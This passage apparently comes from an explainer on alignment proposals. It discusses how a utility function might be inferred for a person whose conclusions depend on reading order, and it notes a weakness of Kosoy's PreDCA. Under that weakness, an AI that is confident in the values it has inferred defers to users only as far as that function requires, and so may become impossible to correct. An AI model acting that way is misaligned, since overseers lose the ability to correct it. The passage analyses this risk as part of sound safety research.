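The construction is less helpful for someone whose conclusions depend on which of two books she reads first. A single utility function could fit her policy without favouring either outcome, by valuing impartiality in histories where she starts with one book and loyalty in histories where she starts with the other. A simpler function might fit almost as well by treating one outcome as an error, but then the choice between her possible selves would depend on which takes fewer bits to describe.

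A user who disagreed with the inferred utility function might not be able to change it. One weakness of PreDCA that Kosoy listed is that once the AI is confident it has identified the right people and their values, it will defer to them only as far as that function requires. She thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger, since users could check what it had inferred before it became too powerful to correct.
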